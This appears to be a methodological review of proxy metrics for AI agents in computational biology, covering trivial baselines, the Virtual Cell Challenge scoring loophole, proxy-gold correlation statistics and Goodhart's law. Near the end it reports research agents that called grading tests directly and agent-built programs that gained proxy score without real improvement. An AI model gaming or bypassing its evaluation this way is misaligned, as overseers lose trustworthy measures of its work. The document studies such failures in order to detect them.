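An agent could easily inherit the older metrics. *Open Problems*, a public benchmark set for single-cell analysis, uses thirteen integration metrics, and *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (2026) lists both silhouettes among them. The overall score gives 60% of its weight to preserving biology and 40% to removing batch effects. Another of the thirteen metrics measures how much less of the variation batch explains after integration. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) notes that this metric can improve when the software discards biological variation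 along with batch effects. Newer work has started to move away from the older metrics. *CellMSA* (2026), for example, uses BRAS for batch removal but keeps the silhouette for cell types.

### When a trivial answer scores well

A trivial control is especially useful when the task is prediction. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers switch off or activate one gene at a time and measure how all the other genes respond in single cells. The task for a model is to predict the response to perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed yet. The trivial control predicts the same response for every gene, the average over all the perturbed cells. Yet in *Systema*, simple averages of this kind performed about as well as three published methods on ten datasets.

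*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains why predicting the same average response for every perturbation can score well. A common metric correlates the predicted and real changes from unperturbed control cells across genes. Perturbed cells often differ from the controls in ways that have little to do with which gene was perturbed. Suppose every perturbation raises gene 1 by 5 units and also raises one of genes 2, 3 and 4 by 1 unit. The real change for one perturbation is then (5, 1, 0, 0), and the average over all three is (5, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Their correlation is 0.98, although the average doesn't show which of genes 2, 3 and 4 responded. If changes are measured from the average perturbed cell instead, the average prediction becomes zero for every gene and earns no credit.

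Simulations supported this account. Across 10,000 artificial datasets, the trivial answer scored better when the shared difference from the controls was larger (r = 0.54). Adding or removing that difference in two real datasets gave correlations of 0.63 and 0.58.

The other fault is that mean squared error counts every gene equally, even though most genes barely respond. Besides trivial controls, Mejia and colleagues used one that should score well. They split the cells that had received a given perturbation in half and used one half to predict the other. No model can be expected to do much better than a repeat of the experiment, so this "technical duplicate" should rank first, but in one of the datasets it ranked last. Each half held only 32 cells, so its averages were noisy, while the trivial prediction averaged over many thousands of cells and had little noise. Across thousands of unaffected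 genes, the duplicate's noise added more error than its real information removed.

It would be reasonable to suspect the control here, since 32 cells is not many. But for one weak perturbation the two halves showed almost no correlation over all genes and a strong one over the five genes that truly responded. The information was there, and the metric buried it. Mejia and colleagues therefore gave each gene a weight *w* based on how strongly it responds to this perturbation compared with all the others:

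weighted error = Σ *wᵢ* (real*ᵢ* − predicted*ᵢ*)².

With these weights the duplicate came first again.

The choice of metric also affects models trained to optimise it. When GEARS, an existing prediction model, was retrained with the weighted error as its target, its median weighted *R*² on pairs of activated genes rose from −0.068 to 0.555. The trivial answer can't score above zero on this metric. An unweighted correlation over the responding genes rose too, so the gain wasn't just an effect of training and testing on the same formula. The improvement was smaller on the harder task of predicting entirely new genes, where the retrained model beat the trivial answer only on the perturbations with the strongest effects.

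Controls can also come in grades. *AmbiModBench* (2026) mixes the trivial answer *m* with a real replicate *q*,

(1 − *a*)*m* + *aq*,

and scores the mixture as *a* goes from 0 to 1, using 490 perturbed genes. A useful proxy should rise steadily, because an agent improves in small steps and needs to see them. The benchmark also shuffles the predicted values among the genes. Some of the scores it examines compare only the overall distribution of values and ignore which gene each belongs to, so the shuffle leaves them unchanged. Such a score can't guide an agent whose job is to say which genes respond.

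Even metrics that pass these tests do not settle which model is best. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets with positive and negative controls, and found that deep-learning models do beat trivial answers on the metrics that pass. *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines* also calibrated its metrics, on seven datasets, and found that complex models often still fail to improve meaningfully on simple linear ones. Part of the disagreement is about whether a model should have to beat a linear model, which can learn something, or only an average, which can't. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, treats the question as open and advises choosing metrics for the intended application. When setting up an agent, it makes sense to include both kinds of baseline among the controls.

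### Looking for cheap ways to raise the number

A metric can rank all the controls correctly and still have a loophole. The best-documented example comes from the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of how human stem cells respond when particular genes are turned down. The contest's three metrics were the perturbation discrimination score (PDS), which measures whether each prediction is closer to its own true response than to the true responses for other perturbations; a score for identifying which genes respond; and the mean absolute error over all genes.

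*Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that multiplying every prediction by a constant can raise PDS. In an invented example with two measured genes, the true response is (4, 2) to perturbation A and (0, 1) to perturbation B. A model predicts (1, 0.5) for A, which has the right proportions but is too small. The contest measured distance by adding up the absolute differences, so the prediction is 4.5 from A and 1.5 from B, and it counts as a miss. Multiplied by ten, the prediction becomes (10, 5), which is 9 from A and 14 from B, so it counts as a perfect match even though its error has doubled.

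They also tried real data, using responses measured in a leukaemia cell line to predict those in the contest's stem cells, across 115 perturbations and 7,581 genes. PDS was barely above 0.5, the value for random guessing, when calculated with the contest's distance. The same predictions scored close to 0.8 with cosine similarity, which compares only direction. Scaling up the predictions steeply raised PDS with the contest's distance, until it levelled off.

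Liu and colleagues, whose team scaled its predictions to suit PDS and finished third in the contest, don't regard this as hacking. They argue that enlarging the predictions makes the score depend more on direction, and that the size of a response is hard to reproduce anyway because it changes with routine choices in data processing. That is a fair argument for scoring direction openly with cosine similarity, which would close the loophole. So would their stricter alternative of scaling each prediction to the size of the true response before measuring the distance.

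Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains that almost every model did worse than the trivial baseline on mean absolute error, the metric that should have discouraged oversized predictions. The rules did not penalize models further for falling below the baseline, so teams could ignore the metric. A metric meant to restrain an agent has to keep lowering the score as results get worse, and somebody should check this by scoring a deliberately terrible output.

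*Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by the entrant claudiachu99, describes how the cell counts and sequencing depth supplied with the task seemed useful for guessing how many genes would respond, without any model of the biology. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, the company Turbine's account of its entry, recommends plotting predictions against real values because odd patterns often reveal a flaw in a metric. Turbine's team found that one metric gave unexpectedly high scores to averaged predictions.

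The organisers responded with an extra prize for the best average rank over seven metrics. For the next contest they moved to a panel of six because, as Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains, a narrow score encourages teams to optimise the score instead of the biology. Teams gain less from a single trick when the panel is wider. But a wider panel won't help much if several of the metrics share a weakness, so each one still needs testing.

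For most projects, an afternoon spent trying to cheat the proxy is enough to find the obvious loopholes. Simple tests include multiplying the output by ten, blurring it, returning the average, returning nothing, and shuffling the labels. If any of these raises the proxy score, an agent that tries hundreds of changes will probably find it too.

### Checking subgroups

The last check would have caught a failure that did not show up in an average. In *Proxy Metrics Can Hide Downstream Collapse*, Cruz Romero (2026) compressed Cellpose-SAM, a program that outlines cells in microscope images, by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Engineers often judge compression by comparing a program's raw output before and after, for example with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two outputs are proportional. This measure takes little computation and needs no labels.

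When he compressed only the stored weights, the usual measures worked well. The relative error of the raw output rose from 0.008 with 8-bit weights to 0.095 with 4-bit weights and 1.038 with the most extreme compression, which caused catastrophic failure in about 98% of cases. Anyone using the proxy would rightly have rejected that version, although it was twelve times smaller than the original.

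Then he also compressed the intermediate values that the program calculates as it runs. At 8 bits the cosine similarity was 0.944, which looks excellent, but the program found no cells at all in 89 of 245 images. The results differed greatly between types of image:

| Images | Number | Cosine similarity | Images with no cells found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, low density | 33 | 0.972 | 73% |
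| Fluorescent cancer-cell nuclei | 47 | 0.963 | 0% |
| Stem cells, medium density | 33 | 0.956 | 33% |
| Mixed nuclei | 99 | 0.942 | 26% |
| Stem cells, high density | 33 | 0.421 | 85% |

The group with the best similarity had the second-worst outcome. A laboratory that tested the compressed program on fluorescent nuclei would have been very pleased with the results, but would have lost most of its data if it had then used the program on stem cells.

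Cosine similarity would have passed a simple control test here, since it fell to about 0.2 and then to zero as Cruz Romero compressed the intermediate values further and the program stopped finding any cells. It ranked the compression levels correctly but gave no safe cut-off. The likely reason is the way Cellpose-SAM finds cells. It gives each pixel an arrow pointing towards the centre of its cell, and a final step follows the arrows and groups the pixels that end up together into cells. If the arrows no longer agree, that step finds nothing, even when most of the raw numbers have hardly changed. This is Cruz Romero's hypothesis, and he has not yet isolated the cause.

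The study covers one program, and all 99 stem-cell images come from three source images, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. A laboratory can still check for the problem with little effort by running the analysis to its final output and counting the cells, separately for each kind of image it will use. If the program finds no cells in an image known to be full of them, the laboratory can detect the failure without hand-drawn outlines.

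### An agent that rebuilt its own proxy

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that entered the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge with a researcher directing them. Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had no perturbation data, and could submit only two entries a day. In 34 days the system ran 4,550 experiments but received 47 official scores, so nearly all its decisions depended on a local proxy.

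An agent built the first proxy by copying the official formulas and applying them to two public cell lines that it had kept out of training. The metrics were right, but both lines resembled the training data and all the chosen genes had strong effects, so the proxy overstated the official score threefold and hardly tracked it. On the second day the system switched to a stem-cell line that, like the contest's lines, was unlike anything in the training data.

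The switch left a different fault in place. One of the six official metrics gives zero for any error above a fixed threshold, and every candidate's error so far had been above it. In one run, all 108 complete results scored zero on that metric. Better predictions of the size of a response therefore did not raise the score, and the search did not favor them. The researcher noticed the zeros and asked for lower error. The system then added the raw error as a separate objective, and the largest gain of the campaign followed.

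In the next disagreement, an entry gained 0.0115 on the official score but lost 0.010 on the proxy. An agent traced this to sequencing depth. The local stem-cell data had about 54,000 RNA molecules counted per cell, compared with about 20,000 in the contest data, and so were much less noisy. The agent randomly discarded counts from the stem-cell data until the depths matched. The revised proxy ranked four earlier entries in the same order as the official score, and its correlation with that score over the campaign was 0.88, compared with 0.24 for the first proxy.

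This was a single campaign with many changes made at once, so we don't know exactly how much each repair contributed. The three repairs made the local data resemble the real task and made small improvements visible. They kept the official formulas unchanged and required no new metric.

The problem also remained hard with a better proxy. The contest scales its metrics so that the average response scores 0 and a repeat of the experiment scores 1. The system's final entry scored 0.2199 on new cell lines and placed 102nd of 807 teams. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the winning team scored 0.4399.

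## Measuring how closely a proxy follows the gold standard

The repaired proxy in the Virtual Cell campaign had a correlation of 0.88 with the official score, compared with 0.24 for the one it replaced. Trusting the new proxy and rejecting the old one on this basis would have been right. But a correlation depends heavily on which candidates are included and how many there are, and even an accurate one doesn't show what will happen once an agent starts optimizing the proxy.

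### Running the test

To test a proxy, researchers need a set of candidates that range from poor to good, preferably from several short trial runs. They score each candidate with both the proxy and the gold standard, then report the rank correlation between the two scores, the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly, and how well the proxy identifies the best candidates.

The share of pairs is the percentage of all possible pairs in which the candidate with the higher proxy score also has the higher gold-standard score. The five cell-counting programs from earlier make ten pairs. Smoothness orders only two correctly (A against B, and A against C), which is 20%, while guessing would average 50%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI systems that review research papers, counts a tie as half a correct answer, so a measure that gives everything the same score gets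 exactly 50%.

Kendall's tau expresses the same information on a scale from −1 to +1. If *C* pairs are in the right order and *D* in the wrong order, with no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

which is −0.60 for the cell example. The share of correct pairs is (1 + τ)/2. When there are ties, *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), a study of how language models rate potential partners, uses a version called tau-b. It replaces the bottom line with √((*C* + *D* + *T*₁)(*C* + *D* + *T*₂)), where *T*₁ and *T*₂ count the pairs tied on only one of the two scores.

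That study also weights each wrongly ordered pair by the gap between its two candidates, since confusing nearly equal candidates does little harm. In the cell example, the gaps in count accuracy total 1.62 over all ten pairs and 1.35 over the eight wrongly ordered pairs, so the weighted error is 1.35/1.62, or 83%.

A proxy can rank poor candidates well but good ones badly, so the top of the list needs its own check. One check counts how many of the proxy's top five are also in the gold standard's top five. Another compares the gold-standard score of the proxy's top candidate with the average across all candidates, which is the expected score of a random choice. *DataSense-Bench* reports this gain alongside the share of correct first choices. For complete runs, counting how many end in regret is also useful. In the study by Horstmann and colleagues, six of eight body-tracking trials ended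 in regret.

How often a proxy picks the best candidate depends on how many candidates there are. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which machine-learning program would perform best, without running any code. One model chose correctly 61.3% of the time from two programs but only 31.1% from five, while its rank correlation hardly changed (0.24 and 0.22). They conclude that the model can't distinguish well between programs in longer lists. But guessing would be right 50% of the time with two programs and 20% with five, so the model did 1.2 times as well as chance with two and 1.6 times as well with five.

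Gold-standard scoring often takes the most resources, and some inputs are more informative than others. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) tested versions of the software that surrounds a language model. They mostly chose tasks on which earlier versions had disagreed, because a task that every version passes doesn't show which is better. They corrected the scores for each task's chance of selection. On a set of command-line tasks, their search used 20% of the usual evaluations and found versions that passed 51.7% of the tasks, compared with 52.8% for the full search. A biologist could likewise do most of her hand counts on images where the programs disagree, as long as she corrects for this when calculating each program's average.

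### Which candidates to compare

Pooling candidates from different tasks can make a useless proxy look good. Suppose three programs are run on easy images and have proxy scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and gold-standard scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91. Three others, run on hard images, have proxy scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 and gold-standard scores of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56. The correlation over all six is 0.96, but within each set it is −1, so an agent that picks the program with the highest proxy score in either set would submit the worst one.

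Pooling several runs can have the same effect if some runs start from much better programs than others. The safest method is to calculate the correlation within each run, then report the average and the lowest value. *KompeteAI* (2025), a system of agents for machine-learning contests, rescales each contest's scores to between 0 and 1 before comparing predicted and actual results. This puts the contests' metrics on the same scale, but one program with a very bad score can leave all the others close together near the top. Using ranks within each contest avoids that problem.

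Pooling doesn't always inflate the result, however. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of programs from the same run with pairs from different runs. One language model ordered 60.4% of the same-run pairs correctly and 61.7% of the others, and a second model's results were almost identical for the two groups.

The range of quality matters too. If the candidates are all similar, chance differences between them hide the relation. Suppose the proxy and the gold standard have a correlation ρ over a wide range of candidates, with a straight-line relation and even scatter. If the proxy scores in a narrower group have only *u* times the original spread, the correlation in that group is

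*r* = *u*ρ / √(1 − ρ² + *u*²ρ²).

With ρ = 0.64, halving the spread lowers the correlation to 0.38, and reducing it to a quarter lowers it to 0.20, even though the proxy is the same. Adding blank outputs and crashed programs to the test can produce a high correlation that is little evidence of how well the proxy chooses between good programs. An agent faces those choices late in a run, so it makes sense to report one correlation for the full range of candidates and another for the better ones.

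### What a weak correlation costs

A simple model shows how much an agent gains by selecting with an imperfect proxy. Put both scores on a standard scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a candidate with proxy score *p* has the gold-standard score

*g* = ρ*p* + √(1 − ρ²) *e*,

where *e* is random, averages zero and does not depend on *p*. The expected gold-standard score is therefore ρ*p*.

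Now suppose that an agent produces *N* independent candidates and submits the one with the highest proxy score. If *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, the submitted candidate's expected gold-standard score is ρ*m*. The best candidate by the gold standard has an expected score of *m*, so the expected selection gap is (1 − ρ)*m*. For ρ = 0.3, in standard deviations:

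| Candidates | Highest proxy score | Gold-standard score of that candidate | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

If count accuracy averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent choosing among 100 candidates by proxy score would submit one with an expected accuracy of 0.84, while the most accurate candidate would be at about 0.93. The submitted candidate's proxy score would be two and a half standard deviations above average.

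Improving the proxy increases the expected gain more than searching through more candidates does. Ten candidates with ρ = 0.6 give an expected gain of 0.92, nearly as much as a thousand candidates with ρ = 0.3.

Scoring a few candidates by the gold standard can also produce a larger gain than a long search with a weak proxy. Choosing the best of three random candidates by the gold standard gives an expected gain of 0.85, more than the weak proxy achieves with 100 candidates. Choosing the best of four gives 1.03, more than the proxy achieves with 1,000. Combining the two methods gives a larger gain still. If the biologist counts cells for the ten of 100 candidates with the highest proxy scores, then picks the best, the expected gain is about 2.0.

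A correlation of 0.3 is not unusually low. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) looked for short-term measures that would predict a long-term result in 307 online experiments. The best combination of these measures had an estimated correlation of 0.30 with the true long-term effect.

The assumption of normality matters most at the top of the range, where the agent picks its candidate. Many scores have a maximum, such as 1 for Dice. Successive versions of one program also resemble each other, so 100 of them offer less choice than 100 independent candidates. The relation between the proxy and the gold standard may also curve, so that the highest proxy scores go with poor results, as they did when the cell-counting agent blurred its images.

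Rare bugs can do even more damage. Suppose a fault in the scoring code gives a random 1 in 100 candidates a proxy score of 4. The correlation falls only from 0.30 to 0.28, a change too small to notice. But if the agent submits a candidate with a faulty score whenever there is one, the expected gain with 100 candidates drops from 0.75 to 0.28, and with 1,000 candidates it is almost zero.

### Converting a published figure

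Zheng and colleagues also measured how well validation scores predict test scores. They collected 895 programs that two agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. When they compared programs in pairs, the one with the higher validation score also had the higher test score 72.2% of the time.

Under the normal model, a proxy with correlation ρ orders this share of random pairs correctly:

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

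A proxy with a correlation of 0.3 orders 60% of pairs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.9 orders 86% correctly. For a proxy that orders 72.2% correctly, Kendall's tau is 2 × 0.722 − 1 = 0.44, and ρ = sin(πτ/2) = 0.64. An agent that used this proxy to choose among 100 candidates would gain 1.60 standard deviations. Language models that read the code and a written report on the data, without running the programs, ordered up to 61.5% of the pairs correctly, which converts to ρ = 0.35 and a gain of 0.89. They take seconds for each comparison, while computing validation scores can take hours.

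The conversion assumes that the pairs are drawn at random from a single group of programs. The collection includes nearly all the possible pairs within tasks (18,438 of 18,786, from 895 programs) and no pairs across tasks. But the pairs mix different runs and both agents. The researchers also limited the number of programs that used the same common method and discarded ambiguous pairs. Both steps probably make the programs easier to tell apart than the candidates in one run.

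The average weights every pair equally, and 73% of the pairs come from the eleven tasks with 50 programs each. The correlation of 0.64 is therefore a rough average for varied programs on a few large tasks, and a laboratory should not expect the same figure for its own agent.

Agreement within runs can also be hard to interpret when most attempted improvements fail to raise the test score. In a separate test on five scientific tasks, Zheng and colleagues examined the steps where an agent called AIDE tried to improve a program. Validation and test scores moved in the same direction in 79% of steps, which is higher than 72.2%. But only 30% of the attempted improvements raised the test score. If the 79% and 30% figures cover the same steps, a rule that always predicted "worse" would have been right about 70% of the time, only about 9 percentage points less often than the validation score.

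### How many candidates are enough

A correlation from a small test is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval starts by transforming the correlation:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

The interval for *z* extends 1.96/√(*n* − 3) on either side, where *n* is the number of candidates, and reversing the transformation converts its ends to correlations. For *r* = 0.3 and 20 candidates, *z* is 0.31 and the margin is 0.48, so the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.66. The expected gain from choosing among 100 candidates could then be from −0.41 to 1.64 standard deviations, so the proxy could be good, useless or slightly harmful.

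With 100 candidates, the interval around an observed correlation of 0.3 narrows to between 0.11 and 0.47. The interval excludes zero once there are about 44 candidates. These calculations assume independent candidates, but 20 successive edits of one program provide less information than 20 separate programs.

A few unusual candidates can also dominate the result. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, checks for this with an effective sample size,

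*n*ₑ = (Σ*d*²)² / Σ*d*⁴,

where *d* is each item's distance from the average proxy value. If 19 candidates lie 1 unit from the average and one lies 5 units away, the effective size is 3. Provenzano studied 262 past experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and found an effective size of about ten for the typical proxy. Two experiments accounted for much of the imbalance. The calculation takes a minute, and anyone who gets a low number should repeat the analysis without the most extreme candidates.

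### When both scores come from the same data

Laboratories often calculate both scores on the same images, which can make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose that a few of the images happen to suit candidate C. They raise its proxy and gold-standard scores together, even if C would do no better than the others on new images. The scores then agree partly because they share the same luck. In terms of covariance, which is correlation before division by the two standard deviations,

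observed covariance = true covariance + covariance of the errors.

Companies that run A/B tests have studied this problem closely. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of its service to random groups of users and compares the results. The outcome it cares about, such as how much customers spend over several years, is often slow to measure and noisy. Analysts therefore search past tests for a faster measure on which the effects tracked the effects on that outcome. Both measures come from the same users, so their errors are correlated.

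The distortion can be large. Tripuraneni and colleagues simulated tests in which the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, while the errors had twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7. With those settings, the observed correlation is about 0.53. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that adding more tests of the same size doesn't remove the bias, because each new test has the same kind of error. Larger tests do reduce the bias.

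A simple remedy is to divide the images at random into two halves, calculate the proxy on one half and the gold standard on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. This removes the chance error that the two scores share when they are calculated on the same images, but each score becomes noisier because it uses fewer images.

Provenzano applied this method to 69 possible proxies. Ranking them by shared error gave much the same order as ranking them by split-half results, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Measures that were closely related among individual customers also tended to have related effects across experiments, so subtracting the shared error removed useful information as well.

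In Provenzano's worked example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the gold standard and an error covariance of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The observed covariances are therefore 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, a difference of 0.8. Subtracting the error covariances leaves A and B in the correct order but shrinks the difference to 0.2. The uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same, so ranking A and B as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

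In simulations based on the Zalando data, the uncorrected measure ordered 81.7% of pairs of proxies correctly. The most aggressive correction scored 64.3%, and a mild one that adjusted only for noise in the proxy did best, at 85.4%. The result depends on the shared error being informative. When Provenzano removed that error from the simulations, the uncorrected measure fell to 60.2%, below nearly all the corrections.

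This is compatible with Bibaut and colleagues, because estimating how strong a relation is and picking the best of several proxies are different problems. A laboratory that wants to predict its expected gain should remove the shared error. One that only wants to choose a proxy may do better with a mild correction or none, if it has few candidate proxies and a noisy gold standard. At Zalando, for example, only about 10% of the variation in measured gold-standard effects was real.

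In either case, the final check on the chosen proxy should use separate data. When Provenzano made decisions and measured their payoff on the same customers, the apparent payoff of the uncorrected ranking rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

### What medicine adds

Medical researchers have worked for decades on proxies they call surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. In multiple sclerosis, for example, relapses in the first year might stand in for lasting disability after two years. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, sets out a strict definition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Under this definition, a surrogate is valid only if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

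*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, the study of relapses, lists four conditions that researchers check in practice:

1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the true outcome.

For an analysis agent, the treatment is an edit to the program. The usual correlation test covers only the third condition. In the cell example, smoothness fails the fourth. Removing specks raised smoothness by 0.10 and count accuracy by 0.16, but blurring, from candidate B to candidate D, raised smoothness by 0.15 and lowered accuracy by 0.18. To predict the change in accuracy, the biologist has to know both how much smoother the outlines became and which edit the agent made.

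The fourth condition is hard to establish from one trial, since a remaining effect may be statistically insignificant only because the trial was too small. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a software guide, lists lack of statistical power as a main difficulty. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

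Researchers combine data from many trials and measure two correlations. The individual-level correlation shows whether patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes. The trial-level correlation shows whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

An agent needs the equivalent of the trial-level correlation, because a proxy that separates easy images from hard ones may still fail to show whether an edit improves the gold-standard score. To measure this correlation, a laboratory can apply a few dozen edits to several starting programs, record how much each edit changes both scores, and correlate the changes.

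### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

An archive of A/B tests gives companies this kind of evidence, since each test records how one change affected both measures. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the gold standard:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / true variance of the proxy's effects).

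A proxy's quality depends on both its alignment and its noise, so the best proxy depends on how much data there is. Suppose proxy X has a true correlation of 0.9 but, on ten images, eight times as much noise as real variation (a noise ratio of 8). Its quality is 0.30. Proxy Y has a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.56, so its quality is higher, at 0.40. With 100 images, both noise ratios fall to a tenth of those values, and X is better, with a quality of 0.67 compared with 0.49 for Y.

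A laboratory can also combine a proxy with a small number of gold-standard measurements. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) uses past experiments to decide how much weight each should get. It applies the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 versions, where clicks are the proxy and plays are the gold standard. The best rule uses clicks alone for tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group. Clicks get 52% of the weight at 5 million users per group and only about 10% at 25 million, because a test that large can measure plays well enough directly.

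Chou's simulations also showed that when people relied on the proxy alone, larger tests made them more likely to approve a change that had no effect on the gold standard, unless the true correlation was perfect. The change still had a real effect on the proxy, and a larger test detected that effect more reliably.

The weights assume normally distributed effects. Chou repeated the simulations with more extreme effects and reached the same main conclusions. But extreme effects on the proxy still tended to accompany extreme effects on the gold standard in those simulations, so they don't cover a proxy whose highest values come from bugs.

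Another way to compare proxies is to replay past decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix estimated the total gain it would have made by following each of several decision rules in 123 past tests. A new proxy did better than the existing one, and the company adopted it. Laboratories can do the same with old agent runs by taking the saved candidate that each proxy ranks first in every run and comparing these candidates' gold-standard scores. This directly measures the decision the agent will make, but only for the kinds of candidates that the old runs produced.

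### Why raising the proxy may not raise the gold standard

Two scores can rise together because something else improves both. For example, a program that handles specks well produces smoother outlines and better counts. If an agent blurs the image, the outlines get smoother but the specks are handled no better, so the correlation among earlier programs doesn't apply to that edit.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also notes that Prentice's conditions do not account for common causes of the surrogate and the true outcome, and that adjusting for the surrogate in an analysis is not the same as controlling it in an experiment. As a result, a treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which is known as the "surrogate paradox".

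Provenzano notes that earlier researchers expected clickbait headlines could raise clicks and reduce purchases, even though users who click more also buy more. At Netflix, however, Chou found a strong linear relationship between the effects of changes on clicks and their effects on plays. Each kind of change therefore has to be tested to see whether the proxy still follows the gold standard.

Bibaut and colleagues describe what we must assume to predict a new change's effect on the gold standard from its effect on the proxy. The simplest assumption is that the change affects the gold standard only through the proxy. A weaker assumption allows the change to affect the gold standard in other ways, as long as the size of those effects is unrelated to the size of its effect on the proxy. The prediction then covers only the part of the effect that passes through the proxy.

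Blurring breaks even the weaker assumption, because stronger blurring makes the outlines smoother but also merges more cells. Such cases are more likely when an agent searches for edits, because it keeps those that raise the proxy most, including any that do so by damaging the result. The test edits should therefore include some that an agent made specifically to raise the proxy. If these improve the gold-standard score less than ordinary edits with the same proxy gain, the correlation among ordinary candidates overstates how much the agent will improve the gold-standard score.

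## How the link breaks as the proxy is optimised, and how to notice during a run

A proxy can pass every test before a run and still fail during it, because the agent keeps producing candidates that the proxy was never tested on. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes less informative when people try to raise it.

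### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms:

- In the regressional form, the proxy equals the true objective plus random error, so picking the highest proxy score also picks a lucky error. The chosen candidate is still better than average by the gold standard, but less so than its proxy score suggests.
- In the extremal form, the highest proxy scores lie in a range where the proxy and the objective are related differently. A wind gauge that reads too low in storms, for example, is a poor guide to storm damage even if it works perfectly on ordinary days.
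- In the causal form, somebody changes the proxy by a route that does not affect the objective. If a teacher raises the students' marks, the students have not learned any more.
- In the adversarial form, another party with different goals exploits the measure. According to a well-known story, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Blurring in the cell-counting example belongs to the causal form. Several forms can occur together.

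The regressional form is the easiest to deal with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Anyone who knows how strongly height and skill are correlated can discount the tallest player's expected skill, and the expected-gain formula in the previous section applies the same discount. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relation can change abruptly outside the observed range.

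The distribution of the errors also matters. Normally distributed errors produce only the regressional form, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are more common than equally large differences in true quality, a higher proxy score can go with a lower true score among the top candidates. The rare scoring bugs described in the previous section could produce such errors.

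The adversarial form used to be mostly theoretical for AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect to observe it because language models were then too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately. But *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes research agents that called the grading tests directly, bypassing the models they were supposed to work with.

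### A motif search that went past its best result

Transcription factors are proteins that control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. A motif-discovery program tries to work out a factor's motif from stretches of DNA where the factor binds. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had language-model agents write such programs and improve them over repeated attempts.

The main measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a motif gives a higher score to a stretch of DNA that the factor binds than to one it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect motif gives 1. The agents' proxy used 15 synthetic factors, while the gold standard used real data for 53 factors, with random pieces of the human genome as the unbound examples. Smith applied the gold standard to 256 programs saved at various points in the runs.

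In the run with the steepest fall in gold-standard score, that score was 0.816 early on, 0.844 in the middle and 0.699 at the end, while the proxy climbed to 1.02. An agent that submitted the program with the highest proxy score would have had a selection gap of at least 0.145. In the runs with the shortest instructions, the gold-standard score was still rising mid-run, from 0.859 to 0.874.

AUROC can't exceed 1, so the proxy must have included something else, probably a speed bonus, which is listed in the feedback that agents received during Smith's earlier motif search. With such a bonus, an agent can gain points by making its program faster without finding better motifs. A program from another run scored 1.0197 on the proxy but returned no motifs on real data. Running it once on a real file would have exposed the problem.

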